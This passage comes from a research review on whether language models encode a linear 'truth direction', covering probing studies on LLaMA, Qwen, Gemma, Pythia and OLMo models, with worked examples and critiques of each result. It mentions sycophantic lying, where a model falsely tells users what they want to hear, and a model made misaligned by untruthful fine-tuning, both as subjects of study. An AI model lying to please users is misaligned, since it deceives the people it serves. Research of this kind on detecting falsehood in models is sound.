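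The misaligned model resembles Joshi and colleagues' Alpaca after untruthful fine-tuning, because in both cases training on bad answers about one subject affected answers about very different subjects. In the misaligned model, the truth probe's scores changed too. But its scores for neutral falsehoods hardly moved, which would be odd if the model had switched to imitating a speaker who is unreliable about everything.

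## The view that the direction comes with scale and knowledge

A model can recognize "The city of Chicago is in Canada" as false only if it has learned where Chicago is, and larger models learn more such facts. Marks and Tegmark also proposed that small models mainly represent surface features of a text, such as which words it contains, while larger ones also represent more general, abstract properties, possibly including truth. This would help explain why different topics share a direction. A small model might encode correct geography and correct arithmetic separately, while a larger one might represent what they have in common.

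### Three sizes of LLaMA-2

The proposal rests largely on plots of "larger than" and "smaller than" statements in three LLaMA-2 models. In the 7-billion-parameter model, the statements cluster by features such as whether they contain "eighty". In the 13-billion-parameter model, true statements separate from false ones, but in opposite directions for the two kinds of comparison. In the 70-billion-parameter model, true statements separate from false ones along the same direction for both kinds.

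Opposite directions like these could come from the second feature that Marks and Tegmark suspect, such as close association, which is negatively correlated with truth in negated statements. Suppose truth shifts the hidden state by *a* in one direction, and association shifts it by *b* in a perpendicular direction. True plain statements then differ from false ones by (a, b), and true negated statements differ from false ones by (a, −b). The cosine between these two shifts is (a² − b²) / (a² + b²).

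| Strength of truth (a) | Strength of association (b) | Cosine | Arrangement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | −0.8 | nearly opposite |
| 2 | 2 | 0 | perpendicular |
| 3 | 1 | 0.8 | nearly aligned |

If truth becomes stronger relative to association, a model can therefore go from opposite directions to a shared one without learning a new feature. City statements show the same sequence across the layers of Llama-2-13B, and Marks and Tegmark suggest that later layers of one model may resemble larger models in this respect.

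In all three rows, a probe that used only the first coordinate would classify both kinds of statement correctly. But a difference-in-means probe fitted on the top row's plain statements would point along (1, 3). Its inner product with the shift for negated statements, (1, −3), is −8, so it would reverse their labels. This kind of transfer failure shows that another feature is stronger than truth, but the model may still have a general truth direction.

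Even the smallest LLaMA-2 model, with 7 billion parameters, may have information about whether a statement is true. When Marks and Tegmark patched its hidden states, they found that the full stop carries information about the whole statement, as it does in the 13-billion-parameter model. The truth signal in the smaller model may be too weak to appear in a plot of the two leading directions.

Probes also transferred better in the two larger models than in the smallest. Marks and Tegmark point out that although a larger model should judge statements better, a probe fitted on one topic need not work better on another. In both larger models, probes transferred almost perfectly from number comparisons to Spanish translations with every fitting method tested. In the smallest model, the difference-in-means probe did worse than logistic regression and contrast-consistent search.

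The improvement from 13 to 70 billion parameters is less consistent. Although the plot shows a common direction in the largest model, a probe fitted on "larger than" statements is barely better than guessing on "smaller than" ones, and transfer from plain to negated city statements is worse than in the 13-billion-parameter model. Marks and Tegmark could not explain why, in the largest model, the difference in means for plain and negated city statements together performed poorly while the difference in means for number comparisons performed well.

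### Random weights and negated statements

In *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested whether a probe could create a truth direction that the model doesn't have. They gave Llama-3.1-8B random weights and fitted four kinds of probe on its hidden states for statements about classes of animals. On held-out statements, logistic regression and a support vector machine (another linear method) had an AUC of 0.50, while a small neural network scored 0.52 and the difference in means scored 0.58. With the model's trained weights, all four had an AUC of 1.0.

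A network with random weights still passes on some information about which words a sentence contains, so the test is also a rough check that the wording does not reveal the labels. It covers only one dataset and does not show which property the model learned to represent. Every theory that attributes the direction to pretraining predicts the same result.

Bao and colleagues then compared eight Llama models on six topics: animal classes, cities, chemical symbols, inventors, Spanish translations and assorted facts. They fitted probes on affirmative statements and tested them on negations of the same statements, so the test required no new knowledge. They counted a topic as a success if the AUC was above 0.5.

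| Models | Successful topics out of six |
|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B, base and chat | 0 |
| Llama-2-13B, base and chat | 4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, base and instruction-tuned | 4 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, base | 5 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, instruction-tuned | 6 |

A probe can have an AUC above 0.5 and still misclassify many statements, so the failures are more informative than the successes. A probe scoring at random would fall below 0.5 on all six topics only about once in 64 times, so the Llama-2-7B probes probably reverse the labels, as they would if association were a stronger signal than truth.

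Size alone doesn't explain the results in the table. Llama-3.1-8B is barely larger than Llama-2-7B, yet it succeeds on four topics and matches a Llama-2 model with 13 billion parameters. The two versions of Llama-3.1-70B are the same size and differ only in their later training.

Bao and colleagues conclude that some models lack a consistent truth direction. They argue that this lack, rather than the probing method, explains why Levinstein and Herrmann found that earlier probes failed on negated statements. But a probe fitted only on affirmative statements can fail on negated ones even if a consistent direction exists.

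*The Anatomy of a Truth Direction* (Vicidomini, 2026), a preprint by an independent researcher, shows this happening in Qwen2.5-1.5B, which has about a fifth as many parameters as Llama-2-7B. A direction computed from affirmative statements had an AUC of 0.981 on new affirmative statements but only 0.079 on negated ones, an almost complete reversal. A direction computed from both affirmative and negated statements had an AUC of 0.954 on negated statements about facts not used to fit it.

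In this 1.5-billion-parameter model, the truth directions for affirmative and negated statements have a cosine of −0.415. If they are equally long, the component they share is about 0.64 times as strong as the component that changes sign between them. A general truth direction can therefore exist in a model of this size without being the dominant one. Greater size may make it dominant, but does not seem necessary for it to exist.

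The direction also extends to other sentence structures in Llama-3.1-8B. Bao and colleagues fitted probes on simple statements and tested them on pairs of statements joined by "and" or "or". All the probes beat chance, although on three topics they did clearly better with "and" than with "or".

### Knowledge and truth during training

Checkpoints saved during a model's training allow a cleaner comparison, because what the model knows changes while its size stays fixed. Ravfogel and colleagues examined 15 checkpoints of Pythia-6.9B. They joined four statements from CounterFact, with the first three either all true or all false. They measured how often the model's top prediction correctly completed the last statement, and how well a linear probe could tell a true context from a false one. They also measured the entropy gap, which is how much more uncertain the model is about the last word after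 false statements than after true ones.

| Training step | Facts completed correctly | Probe AUC | Entropy gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0.383 | 0.001 |
| 1,000 | 0.6% | 0.467 | 0.005 |
| 3,000 | 24.2% | 0.587 | 0.219 |
| 5,000 | 43.5% | 0.648 | 0.217 |
| 10,000 | 54.7% | 0.667 | 0.286 |
| 20,000 | 65.5% | 0.754 | 0.355 |
| 80,000 | 82.2% | 0.799 | 0.419 |
| 130,000 | 85.8% | 0.783 | 0.565 |
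| 143,000 | 87.5% | 0.831 | 0.518 |

The three measures rose almost together. By step 5,000, the number of facts the model could complete had reached half its final value, the probe's gain over chance had reached 45%, and the entropy gap had reached 42%. But in the small transformer that the same researchers trained on artificial texts, memorization was nearly complete long before truth became readable.

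Ravfogel and colleagues still see some sign of those two phases, because the entropy gap keeps widening after memorization has slowed. They suggest that the phases overlap because Pythia keeps encountering new facts. If the model memorized each fact first and only later recognized its false versions, the change would look gradual when averaged over facts learned at different times. The table is consistent with this explanation but can't confirm it.

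Small changes in the AUC are not very informative. The untrained model scores 0.383 when it should score about 0.5, and the score falls from 0.835 to 0.783 between steps 120,000 and 130,000 before recovering. The overall rise is much larger than these fluctuations.

The probe's final AUC of 0.831 is surprisingly low given how many facts the model has learned. At the end of training, the model completes 87.5% of the facts correctly, so it should almost always have learned at least one of the facts in the preceding statements. If it registered every falsehood it could recognize, a probe should separate true contexts from false ones almost perfectly. Either the model often fails to compare a statement with the facts it has learned, or it doesn't keep the result in a form the probe can detect.

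*Scaling Laws for Safety Probes* (2026) extends the comparison to more recent and larger open models, the 7- and 32-billion-parameter versions of OLMo-3. Each probe reads the last token and is fitted on a million labels. These are its errors on truth at different points in pretraining:

| Point in pretraining | OLMo-3 7B | OLMo-3 32B |
|---|---|---|
| After 10,000 steps (7B) or 15,000 (32B) | 0.286 | 0.177 |
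| End of the first stage | 0.151 | 0.103 |
| Released base model | 0.111 | 0.072 |

At the end of the first stage, the larger model's error is about a third lower than the smaller model's, and the difference is similar in the released models, so size still makes a difference in current models. However, training reduced the smaller model's error by 61%, and its released version was nearly as good as the larger model was at the end of the first stage.

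These results are less informative about why topics share a direction. A probe trained on a million labels can combine features that work for different kinds of statement, so a lower error does not by itself mean that the model uses a more general feature. Larger models also tend to have larger hidden states, which give a probe more inputs.

### Size or knowledge

Size may matter only because larger models store more facts. *Beyond the Black Box* (Gan, Ren and colleagues, 2026) reports a finding by Lu and colleagues that the number of facts a model can store grows linearly with its size. Small and large models trained in the same way therefore differ in how much they store as well as in size.

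Vicidomini measured knowledge separately in 14 models of up to about 3 billion parameters. He gave each model 200 prompts from CounterFact and counted a fact as known if the model's most likely continuation contained the answer within eight tokens. He then took 250 pairs of true and false statements that differed only in the answer, and read the hidden states at the full stop. Reading them at the answer itself would have mixed the difference between the two words with the difference in truth.

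He subtracted one hidden state in each pair from the other, found the single direction along which these differences are largest, and compared it with a probe fitted by logistic regression.

| Model | Facts known | AUC of single axis | AUC of probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 28% | 0.705 | 0.762 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 32% | 0.792 | 0.854 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-3B | 32% | 0.790 | 0.848 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 38% | 0.831 | 0.882 |
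| Llama-3.2-1B | 36% | 0.690 | 0.831 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 42% | 0.785 | 0.903 |
| OLMo-2-1B | 33% | 0.616 | 0.644 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 36% | 0.777 | 0.875 |
| Gemma-2-2B, instruction-tuned | 34% | 0.876 | 0.883 |

Qwen2.5-1.5B and Qwen2.5-Coder-3B are the most useful pair to compare because they differ in size but not in estimated knowledge. The second is twice as large, but the estimate is 32% of the facts for both, and their AUCs are almost identical. The standard 3-billion-parameter Qwen model has a higher knowledge estimate and a higher AUC. Within this family, readability seems to follow knowledge more closely than size. But each knowledge estimate has a margin of error of about 6 percentage points, so three models are not enough to settle the question.

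Across all 14 models, the correlation between the share of facts known and the probe's AUC is only about 0.42. A simple calculation gives an idea of how strong the relationship should be if knowledge were all that mattered. Suppose that a model knows a fraction *k* of the facts. It gives true statements about known facts high scores, false ones low scores, and all other statements random scores in between. A random true statement then outscores a random false one unless the model knows neither fact, in which case the chance is one half:

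AUC = 1 − (1 − k)² / 2

For Qwen2.5-1.5B, with *k* at 0.32, the formula predicts an AUC of 0.77. The probe's AUC is higher, which is possible because a model may distinguish true statements from false ones even when it fails to produce the facts in the completion test. For OLMo-2-1B, the formula predicts about 0.78, but the probe reaches only 0.644. That model seems to store many facts whose truth a probe cannot read from its hidden states. Like the final Pythia result, this suggests that knowledge is necessary for a truth direction but not sufficient.

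Vicidomini also claims that a single axis captures less of the truth signal when a model knows fewer of the facts. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, the axis trails the probe by 0.051 on 45 pairs of common facts and by 0.062 on the more obscure CounterFact pairs. The 0.011 difference between these gaps is too small to be much evidence for this with so few pairs.

He reports that, within each family of models, the gap between axis and probe shrinks as knowledge increases, but his figures include several exceptions. The gap is slightly larger in Qwen2.5-1.5B than in the less knowledgeable 0.5-billion-parameter version, and it is also larger in the more knowledgeable of the two Granite models he tested. Across all 14 models, the correlation between knowledge and the gap is about −0.07, or practically zero.

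He interprets the gap as a sign that truth takes up more dimensions when the model has learned fewer facts. But the logistic regression probe is also a single direction, since any weighted sum of directions is itself a direction. The gap shows that the axis along which the pairs differ most is not the best one for classifying statements, which doesn't imply that truth needs several dimensions. Facts the model hasn't learned would lower the AUC even if truth had a single perfect direction, as the formula above illustrates.

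Mixing different kinds of material has a much larger effect. When Vicidomini combined CounterFact with TruthfulQA, the single axis's score fell from 0.792 to 0.638, while the probe's fell only from 0.854 to 0.841. In this model, the dominant axis appears to vary with the kind of statement, but a probe can still find a compromise that works almost as well on the mixture.

Individual components of small models also depend on context. Liu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Training-free Truthfulness Detection via Sparse MLP Value Vectors*, studied feed-forward networks in four models with about 2 to 7 billion parameters. Such a network's output is a weighted sum of fixed vectors, and the weights depend on the text. For a small minority of these vectors, the weight is consistently larger, or consistently smaller, for the right answer to a multiple-choice question than for the wrong ones. But the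 typical weight varies so much between questions that no single threshold separates right answers from wrong ones across all of them. These vectors therefore help to compare answers to the same question, but none is a general truth signal on its own.

Later training can also make a direction more prominent without adding knowledge. Instruction tuning raised the AUC of the single axis in Gemma-2-2B from 0.777 to 0.876, although the tuned model completed slightly fewer facts correctly. The probe's AUC hardly changed, so the information was already present before tuning, which mainly brought the dominant axis closer to the best axis for classification. *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes* finds that post-training lowers the probe's error in both sizes of OLMo-3, whether the probe is trained on few labels or many.

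To separate size from knowledge properly, researchers would need to train models of several sizes on the same text until they knew the same facts, then compare the directions. Results from a few existing models, such as the three Marks and Tegmark studied, can be misleading. Vicidomini first concluded from four models that how attention and feed-forward networks affect the truth signal in later layers depends on model size, but the pattern disappeared when he measured ten.

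### Scale as a condition and as a cause

Size would not explain why training produces truth directions, even if larger models always had better ones. Small and large models learn by lowering the same prediction loss. A larger model can store more facts and make finer distinctions, but it will represent truth only if something in training favours doing so.

Model size could still determine whether a weak incentive has any effect, and the Wikipedia documents suggest that the incentive to track truth may be very weak. A small model may gain more by using its limited capacity for grammar and common facts, while a larger one has capacity left for less useful features. This would explain why the truth direction becomes more prominent with size and keeps improving late in training. No experiment has tested this explanation directly.

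The one-layer transformer that Ravfogel and colleagues trained formed no truth direction when its hidden states were too small, although a model tiny by current standards was large enough. Capacity alone was not enough, since the same transformer formed no truth direction when every training text was true.

Similarities between models of different sizes also suggest that the training text matters. Vicidomini computed separate truth axes for different categories of fact and compared how these axes are arranged in 14 models from six families. The arrangements were similar to some extent in all 91 pairs of models, with an average agreement of 0.798 after correction for measurement error. Some of the models were trained on other models' outputs, but this does not fully explain the agreement, since two models trained without such outputs had higher agreement with the rest than the models trained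 with them.

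## The view that narrower features pass for one truth direction

The explanations so far assume that truth probes detect one property that different kinds of statement share. Sceptics suspect that the probes detect something narrower. The probes may detect how likely a text is, in which case the direction needs no special explanation, because pretraining directly rewards predicting likely text. Or they may detect a different property for each task, in which case there is no shared cause to look for.

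### Probes that fail on "not"

In *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, Levinstein and Herrmann (2023) argued for scepticism, first by assuming that language models have beliefs and testing two ways of measuring them. These were Azaria and Mitchell's probe, which is a small neural network, and the label-free search by Burns, Ye and colleagues. They used LLaMA 30B, according to their summary, *Still no lie detector for LLMs*, and both methods failed to generalize in very basic ways. Azaria and Mitchell's probe failed on statements containing "not", so Levinstein and Herrmann concluded that it had learned a feature that correlates with truth only in its training data.

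They also argue on conceptual grounds that, even if models have beliefs, these methods are unlikely to find them. For example, the label-free search could pick up whether a claim is commonly believed, since people who accept a claim usually reject its negation. The simple statements that Marks and Tegmark used do not separate truth from common belief.

### Likely text as a rival

To test whether their probes detect likely text, Marks and Tegmark measured how strongly the truth of a statement correlates with the log-probability that Llama-2-70B gives it.

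| Statements | Correlation between truth and log-probability |
|---|---|
| Cities | 0.85 |
| Negated cities | −0.63 |
| Spanish translations | 0.95 |
| Negated translations | −0.89 |

The sign changes because "not" has little effect on which words are likely to appear together. After "The city of Paris is not in", Llama-2-70B gives "France" the highest probability of any country, even though "France" makes the statement false. A probe that detected likelihood would therefore misclassify most negated translations. The probes fitted on both plain and negated city statements classified 96% of the negated translations correctly in the 13-billion-parameter model and 99% in the largest model, so they cannot be relying on likelihood alone.

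The transfer from number comparisons to Spanish words reaches 97% accuracy, but it is weaker evidence on this point. For plain translations, likelihood and truth are almost the same. If true number comparisons are also more likely than false ones, a probe that tracks likelihood could do well on both.

Marks and Tegmark also fitted probes on 10,000 texts that make no factual claims. LLaMA-13B generated the texts, each ending in either the model's most likely token or its 100th most likely. These probes classified plain translations accurately but did worse than chance on some datasets where true statements tend to be improbable. The hidden states therefore contain linear information related to truth that likelihood does not account for. One weakness of this test is that the generated texts often stop mid-sentence, whereas the truth probes read hidden states at a full stop. A model might encode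 likelihood differently in the two places, a problem that doesn't affect the argument from the correlations.

### How association reverses a probe

Likelihood is closely related to association. When association is stronger than truth, it can reverse a probe's labels on negated statements. Fitting the probe on both affirmative and negated statements prevents this. Suppose a hidden state has two numbers, one for truth with a strength of 2 and one for association with a strength of 3. The table gives the scores of two difference-in-means probes, one fitted on the affirmative statements and the other on all four statements.

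| Statement | Label | Hidden state | Affirmative probe | Joint probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The city of Paris is in France. | true | (2, 3) | 26 | 8 |
| The city of Paris is in Spain. | false | (−2, −3) | −26 | −8 |
| The city of Paris is not in Spain. | true | (2, −3) | −10 | 8 |
| The city of Paris is not in France. | false | (−2, 3) | 10 | −8 |

The first probe subtracts (−2, −3) from (2, 3), which gives (4, 6). It classifies both affirmative statements correctly and both negated ones incorrectly. For the second probe, the true statements average (2, 0) and the false ones (−2, 0), because the association values cancel within each group. The difference is (4, 0), which classifies all four statements correctly.

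The first probe's failure fits Levinstein and Herrmann's conclusion about Azaria and Mitchell's probe, but the model in this example does have a truth direction.

### Truth and polarity as two directions

In *Truth is Universal*, Bürger and colleagues turned this idea into a model of the hidden states and fitted it to data. They approximate each hidden state as

hidden state ≈ m + τg + τpq

Here m is the average hidden state for the statement's dataset, τ is 1 for true statements and −1 for false ones, and p is 1 for affirmative statements and −1 for negated ones. The vector g is a general truth direction, and q is a polarity-sensitive one. Bürger and colleagues find g and q by least squares, which minimizes the total squared distance between the actual hidden states and their approximations.

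Subtracting the hidden state for false statements from that for true ones gives 2(g + q) when the statements are affirmative and 2(g − q) when they are negated. If g and q are perpendicular, a probe fitted on affirmative statements works on negated ones only if g is longer than q.

Bürger and colleagues fitted the two vectors to layer 12 of the instruction-tuned Llama-3-8B, leaving out one of six topics at a time and testing on it. On the omitted topic, g had an AUC close to 1 for both affirmative and negated statements. The AUC of q was close to 1 for affirmative statements but close to 0 for negated ones. g also worked for statements joined by "and" or "or" and for German translations, none of which were in the training data. A similar pair of directions appeared in Gemma, Mistral and Llama-2 models, and in the base version of Llama-3-8B.

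This is good evidence for a shared truth feature, at least for simple facts. A separate feature for each topic would not work on a topic left out of the fitting, and the base-model result means that the shared feature does not depend on instruction tuning. But the second direction, q, also needs an explanation. The product τp is 1 for both "Paris is in France" and "Paris is not in France", and −1 when the sentence names Spain instead. In these datasets, q therefore detects association between the things a sentence names, such as Paris and France.

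Ravfogel and colleagues' one-layer transformer ignores negation, so its cancellation mechanism could explain q but not g. The truth co-occurrence and persona hypotheses may explain why a model would also compute g. A source that claims Paris is not in France is as unreliable as one that claims it is in Spain, so truth predicts a source's next claim better than association does.

Poulis and colleagues found that the balance between the two directions changes from layer to layer. At layer 7 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the polarity-sensitive direction explains about 38% of the variation related to truth, and the general one about 10%. At layer 12, each explains about a third. By layer 16, the general direction explains more than the polarity-sensitive one, whose share is shrinking. They conclude that the two-dimensional account describes a transitional stage in the model's processing. The shift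 explains why their probe for plain city statements reverses the labels of negated ones in early layers but not in later ones.

They interpret the early probes as mostly capturing sentence polarity. However, q takes both positive and negative values for affirmative statements and for negated ones, so it does not separate the two. More accurately, these layers encode whether the city and the country belong together but do not yet combine this with "not".

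### Arithmetic, counting and instructions

Poulis and colleagues also tested how far the direction extends beyond simple facts by varying the number of steps needed to check a statement. The statements ranged from single facts to sums with three operations and claims about how many cities in a list are in a given country. When a statement required real counting, truth became readable only in later layers, as it did for arithmetic, and less clearly than for simple facts. The table shows how much of the variation between hidden states at layer 25 lies along the truth probe for each task.

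| Type of statement | Variation along the probe |
|---|---|
| A city is in a country | 17.0% |
| Two city statements joined by "and" | 29.3% |
| A sum with one operation | 1.0% |
| A sum with three operations | 0.5% |
| How many of five cities are in a country | 1.1% |

Classification can be accurate even when the share is small. At layer 25, the probe fitted on one-operation sums had an average AUC of 0.96 on plain, negated and joined city statements. Simple arithmetic and geography therefore share a direction in this model, as we would expect if both reflect a common cause.

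Transfer to harder statements is much worse. A probe fitted on two-operation sums had an AUC below 0.65 on three-operation ones. A probe fitted on statements that count two cities had an AUC of 0.57 on statements that count five, compared with 0.82 for a probe fitted on the five-city statements themselves. Most of the drop occurs when the list grows from two cities to three. With two cities, a model can check two facts separately instead of counting, so counting probably begins at three.

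Poulis and colleagues argue that the model's inability to do the task cannot explain the failure, because the five-city probe works reasonably well. But they acknowledge that this probe may rely on clues specific to the task. They also did not measure whether the models judge these statements correctly. If a model cannot count the cities in a single pass, it has no reliable judgment to encode, and poor transfer is weak evidence about whether it uses one feature or several for statements whose truth it can determine. Longer lists also make the sentences longer, which may affect the hidden states in other ways.

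The prompt changes the direction too. Poulis and colleagues compared bare statements with statements placed between "Is the following correct?" and "Answer:". For simple facts, the two truth directions were almost perpendicular. Differently worded requests for a judgment gave similar directions. With such a request, probes fitted on one-operation sums classified the simple city statements perfectly on average, and those fitted on two-operation sums reached 0.96, although their transfer had been weak on bare statements.

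The cue for an answer appears to matter more than the question. When Poulis and colleagues kept "Is the following correct?" but removed "Answer:", the direction stayed close to the one for bare statements. Replacing the question with "Green table running bright" and keeping "Answer:" still shifted the direction, though less than the full prompt did, and did not improve transfer. A probe applied after this cue may partly detect the answer the model is about to give. Theories about pretraining mainly have to explain the direction in bare statements, where harder arithmetic and simple facts share a direction less strongly.

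### Correctness that depends on the task

Other researchers have studied whether a model's answers are correct, rather than whether statements in its input are true. *LLMs Know More Than They Show* (Orgad, Toker and colleagues, 2024) found that probes for correctness transfer between similar tasks, such as different kinds of factual recall, but fail on tasks that require different skills. *Correctness Is a Direction* (Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues, 2026) says the earlier paper concluded that models encode several distinct notions of truthfulness.

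In *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks* (2025), Azizian, Kirchhof and colleagues tested whether training on more tasks solves the problem. They trained probes on every task except one, and performance on the remaining task fell substantially in all domains. They then fitted a probe to data from the target task but restricted its direction to weighted sums of the six other tasks' probe directions. The results were similarly poor, which suggests that the six directions have little in common with the seventh.

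Nearly perpendicular directions can still share something useful. Suppose that each task's direction is the sum of a common part and a task-specific part, with all parts perpendicular. If the common part has a squared length of 0.1 and the specific part 0.9, any two tasks' directions have a cosine of only 0.1. Averaging several directions preserves the common part while the specific parts partly cancel. The average of n directions has a cosine with the common part of

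√(0.1 / (0.1 + 0.9/n))

This is about 0.32 for one task, 0.63 for six and 0.90 for forty. Poulis and colleagues mention a 2024 study by Junteng Liu and colleagues in which probes trained on a single task failed on others but generalized better after training on more than 40 datasets. A weak common part would explain that pattern. Azizian and colleagues' results suggest that the common part is very weak or absent for correctness across their tasks.

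### What *Correctness Is a Direction* found

Despite its title, *Correctness Is a Direction* also argues for several directions. Armstrong and colleagues give a model a question with each of its candidate answers and record the hidden state at the end of each answer. For each question, they subtract the mean state of the wrong answers from the state of the right one, then average these differences over about fifty questions to get a direction. They choose the answer whose state scores highest along that direction. They tested this method on five instruction-tuned models with 1 to 8 billion parameters.

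When Armstrong and colleagues subtracted the hidden state for an empty answer instead of those for wrong answers, they got a direction that mostly detects whether an answer is present. In most layers of the small models, using this direction to pick answers gave the right one less often than using the direction based on wrong answers.

They also computed a direction from the science questions in ARC-Challenge and used it on other tasks. The figures are changes in accuracy, in percentage points, compared with choosing the answer to which the model assigns the highest probability.

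| Task | Qwen-2.5-1.5B | Gemma-2-2B | Llama-3.2-1B |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge itself | +24.3 | +20.3 | +6.3 |
| School biology | +20.4 | +19.7 | +5.0 |
| World history | +13.5 | +22.4 | +6.8 |
| Sentence completion (HellaSwag) | −11.0 | −16.7 | −26.7 |
| TruthfulQA | +4.8 | +12.9 | +8.6 |
| TruthfulQA, using its own direction | +41.5 | +38.1 | +44.9 |

Armstrong and colleagues compared the directions for ARC-Challenge, biology and TruthfulQA. Most pairs had cosines below 0.17, and none exceeded about 0.31. They conclude that models use independent subspaces for different notions of correctness.

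The biology result counts against that conclusion. In Qwen-2.5-1.5B, the ARC-Challenge and biology directions are nearly perpendicular, yet the ARC-Challenge direction improves accuracy on biology by 20.4 points, while the biology direction does not improve it. Armstrong and colleagues attribute this to the small sets of biology examples, which contain only 10 to 30 questions and include unclear cases. A poorly estimated direction will also be nearly perpendicular to almost any other direction. For example, if the true cosine between two directions is 0.4 and each estimate has a cosine of 0.6 with its true direction, unrelated errors reduce the measured cosine to about 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.4, or 0.14. Computing the same task's direction twice, from separate questions, would show how much of the separation is estimation error.

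The sentence-completion task is a poor test of truth because its correct answer is the most plausible continuation. The large gains on TruthfulQA are more relevant, but they may partly reflect wording, since the right answers are often denials. Armstrong and colleagues describe the TruthfulQA direction as separating calibrated answers from overconfident ones. A wording-only baseline like Garg's would help show how much of the improvement comes from tone.

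Judging single answers is harder than choosing between candidates. On 1,999 question–answer pairs, the ARC-Challenge direction had an AUC of 0.693 in Qwen-2.5-1.5B, compared with 0.578 for the model's log-probabilities. Both are far below the values near 1 for simple factual statements. Armstrong and colleagues also report that the right answer scored higher than all three wrong ones on 69.3% of questions, which is hard to reconcile with the same model's accuracy of about 61%. They seem to have mistaken the AUC for an accuracy.

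When models wrote their own answers to trivia questions, using this direction to choose among five candidates gave 35.3% accuracy, slightly below the 36.0% from taking the model's default answer. Perfect selection would have given 46.7%. Armstrong and colleagues attribute this weak result to the different format of the answers. The direction is therefore useful for ranking short answers in a familiar format, but the results don't establish a general correctness feature or show that the task-specific features have nothing in common.

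### General and specific directions together

In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026), Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues argue that general and domain-specific truth directions coexist, which would explain why some probes transfer widely and others fail. A version of cosine similarity that accounts for how much the hidden states vary in each direction explained at least 95% of the variation in how well probes transferred.

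The adjustment can make a large difference. Suppose a hidden state consists of three independent numbers, the first with a standard deviation of 10 and the others with a standard deviation of 1. Two probes with weights (0.3, 1, 0) and (0.3, 0, 1) have an ordinary cosine of only 0.08. But the first number dominates both probes' scores, so the scores have a correlation of 0.9. If the first number encoded truth, the two probes would usually agree. An ordinary cosine near zero is therefore weak evidence that two probes detect different things, which is another problem for Armstrong and colleagues' conclusion.

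Ying and colleagues suggest that a probe may form a general truth direction by adding together domain-specific ones. If so, the general direction would come from training the probe and would not require a shared cause in pretraining. Testing the probe on a new domain can check this. If the domain-specific directions are perpendicular, a probe along the sum of three of them works on those three domains but does no better than chance on a fourth. Bürger and colleagues' direction works on topics left out of the fitting, so this explanation does not fit the results for simple factual statements well. It fits Azizian and colleagues' results better, since their probes failed on new tasks.

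Post-training, the further training that turns a base model into an assistant, may account for some of the separation. Ying and colleagues found that it substantially reorganizes how models represent truthfulness and moves sycophantic lying, in which a model falsely tells users what they want to hear, further from other kinds of falsehood. All of Armstrong and colleagues' models had been post-trained, so the directions they found may not reflect well what pretraining produced.

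### Several directions for the same statements

Even simple facts may involve several truth directions. In *From Directions to Cones*, Yu, Bulusu and colleagues (2025) asked Qwen2.5 and Gemma-2 models to judge statements about cities, chemical symbols and animal classes with "Yes" or "No". They searched for a cone, the set of all weighted sums of a few perpendicular vectors where no weight is negative. The search favoured vectors that make the model say "Yes" to false statements when added to its hidden states, and "No" to true ones when removed. It also penalized changes to the model's responses to unrelated instructions.

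Yu and colleagues drew 64 random directions from each cone and measured how often removing a direction turned a correct answer into a wrong one. The table gives the average percentages for cones with one to five dimensions.

| Dimensions of the cone | Qwen 3B | Qwen 7B | Qwen 14B | Gemma 2B | Gemma 9B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | 98.6 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Two | 45.1 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
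| Three | 67.2 | 100 | 98.6 | 53.7 | 100 |
| Four | 78.9 | 100 | 91.2 | 43.1 | 98.6 |
| Five | 65.3 | 100 | 100 | 27.1 | 97.3 |

In the three larger models, directions throughout a five-dimensional cone can change the answers. Yu and colleagues conclude that the difference-in-means direction captures only one part of how models represent truth. In Gemma-2-9B, the first vector of each cone has a cosine of 0.12 to 0.23 with that direction, and the other vectors have cosines below 10⁻⁸.

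Cosines this small are unlikely to reflect a property of the model. Gemma-2-9B's hidden states have 3,584 dimensions, and even two unrelated directions in such a space typically have an absolute cosine of about 0.017. The search procedure probably forced the additional vectors to be perpendicular to the difference in means.

The search also selects directions for their effect on the answer. Adding a direction that favours "Yes" would make the model accept false statements, and removing it would make the model reject true ones, whether or not the direction encoded truth. Yu and colleagues found that replacing "Yes" and "No" with "true" and "false" made no significant difference, so the directions do not depend on one pair of words. They could still encode agreement, and the researchers have not yet worked out what the individual vectors mean. Even if all the vectors relate to truth, a single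 judgment could affect the answer through several directions, so a cone does not imply several causes.

### Separate stores for the same fact

The knowledge a model uses to judge statements may also be divided by task. *LMs as Task-Specific Knowledge Bases* (Elhelo, Globerson and Geva, 2026) tracked 230 facts through 105 checkpoints of OLMo-3-7B, using six formats that included completing a sentence, answering an open question and judging whether a statement is true. If all formats drew on the same stored fact, a model that could retrieve it in one format should be able to use it in any other format it had learned to handle. In 47.9% of testable cases, the fact was not yet available in the second format at the expected point, and the figure for a 32-billion-parameter model was 50.3%.

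Elhelo and colleagues also searched four fully trained models for small sets of components that support one fact in one format. In OLMo-2-7B, removing such a set for the official languages of countries reduced accuracy on the targeted fact and format by 29% to 89%. Accuracy on the same fact in other formats, and on other facts in the same format, changed by at most 8%.

This may help explain why Ravfogel and colleagues' probe for false contexts did worse in Pythia-6.9B than the model's success at completing facts would suggest. A model may be able to use a fact to complete a sentence but not to check one. Separate stores do not rule out a common truth direction, since checks that use different components could still write their results to the same direction. But for a theory that derives the direction from a model's knowledge, the relevant knowledge is what the model can use to check a statement,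 which completion tests may overestimate.

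## Does the model use the direction when it predicts?

If models encode truth because it helps them predict text, changing the encoding should change their predictions, even on ordinary text that isn't about whether something is true. If the direction is a by-product of something else, a probe could detect it even though later layers don't use it.

If models ignored the direction, that would count heavily against the view that tracking truth helps prediction. Evidence that they use it would support the view less strongly, because a model can use something that formed for another reason. For example, when Ravfogel and colleagues trained their simplest model only on true texts, it still became less confident after false pairs, even though doing so had never lowered its loss during training.

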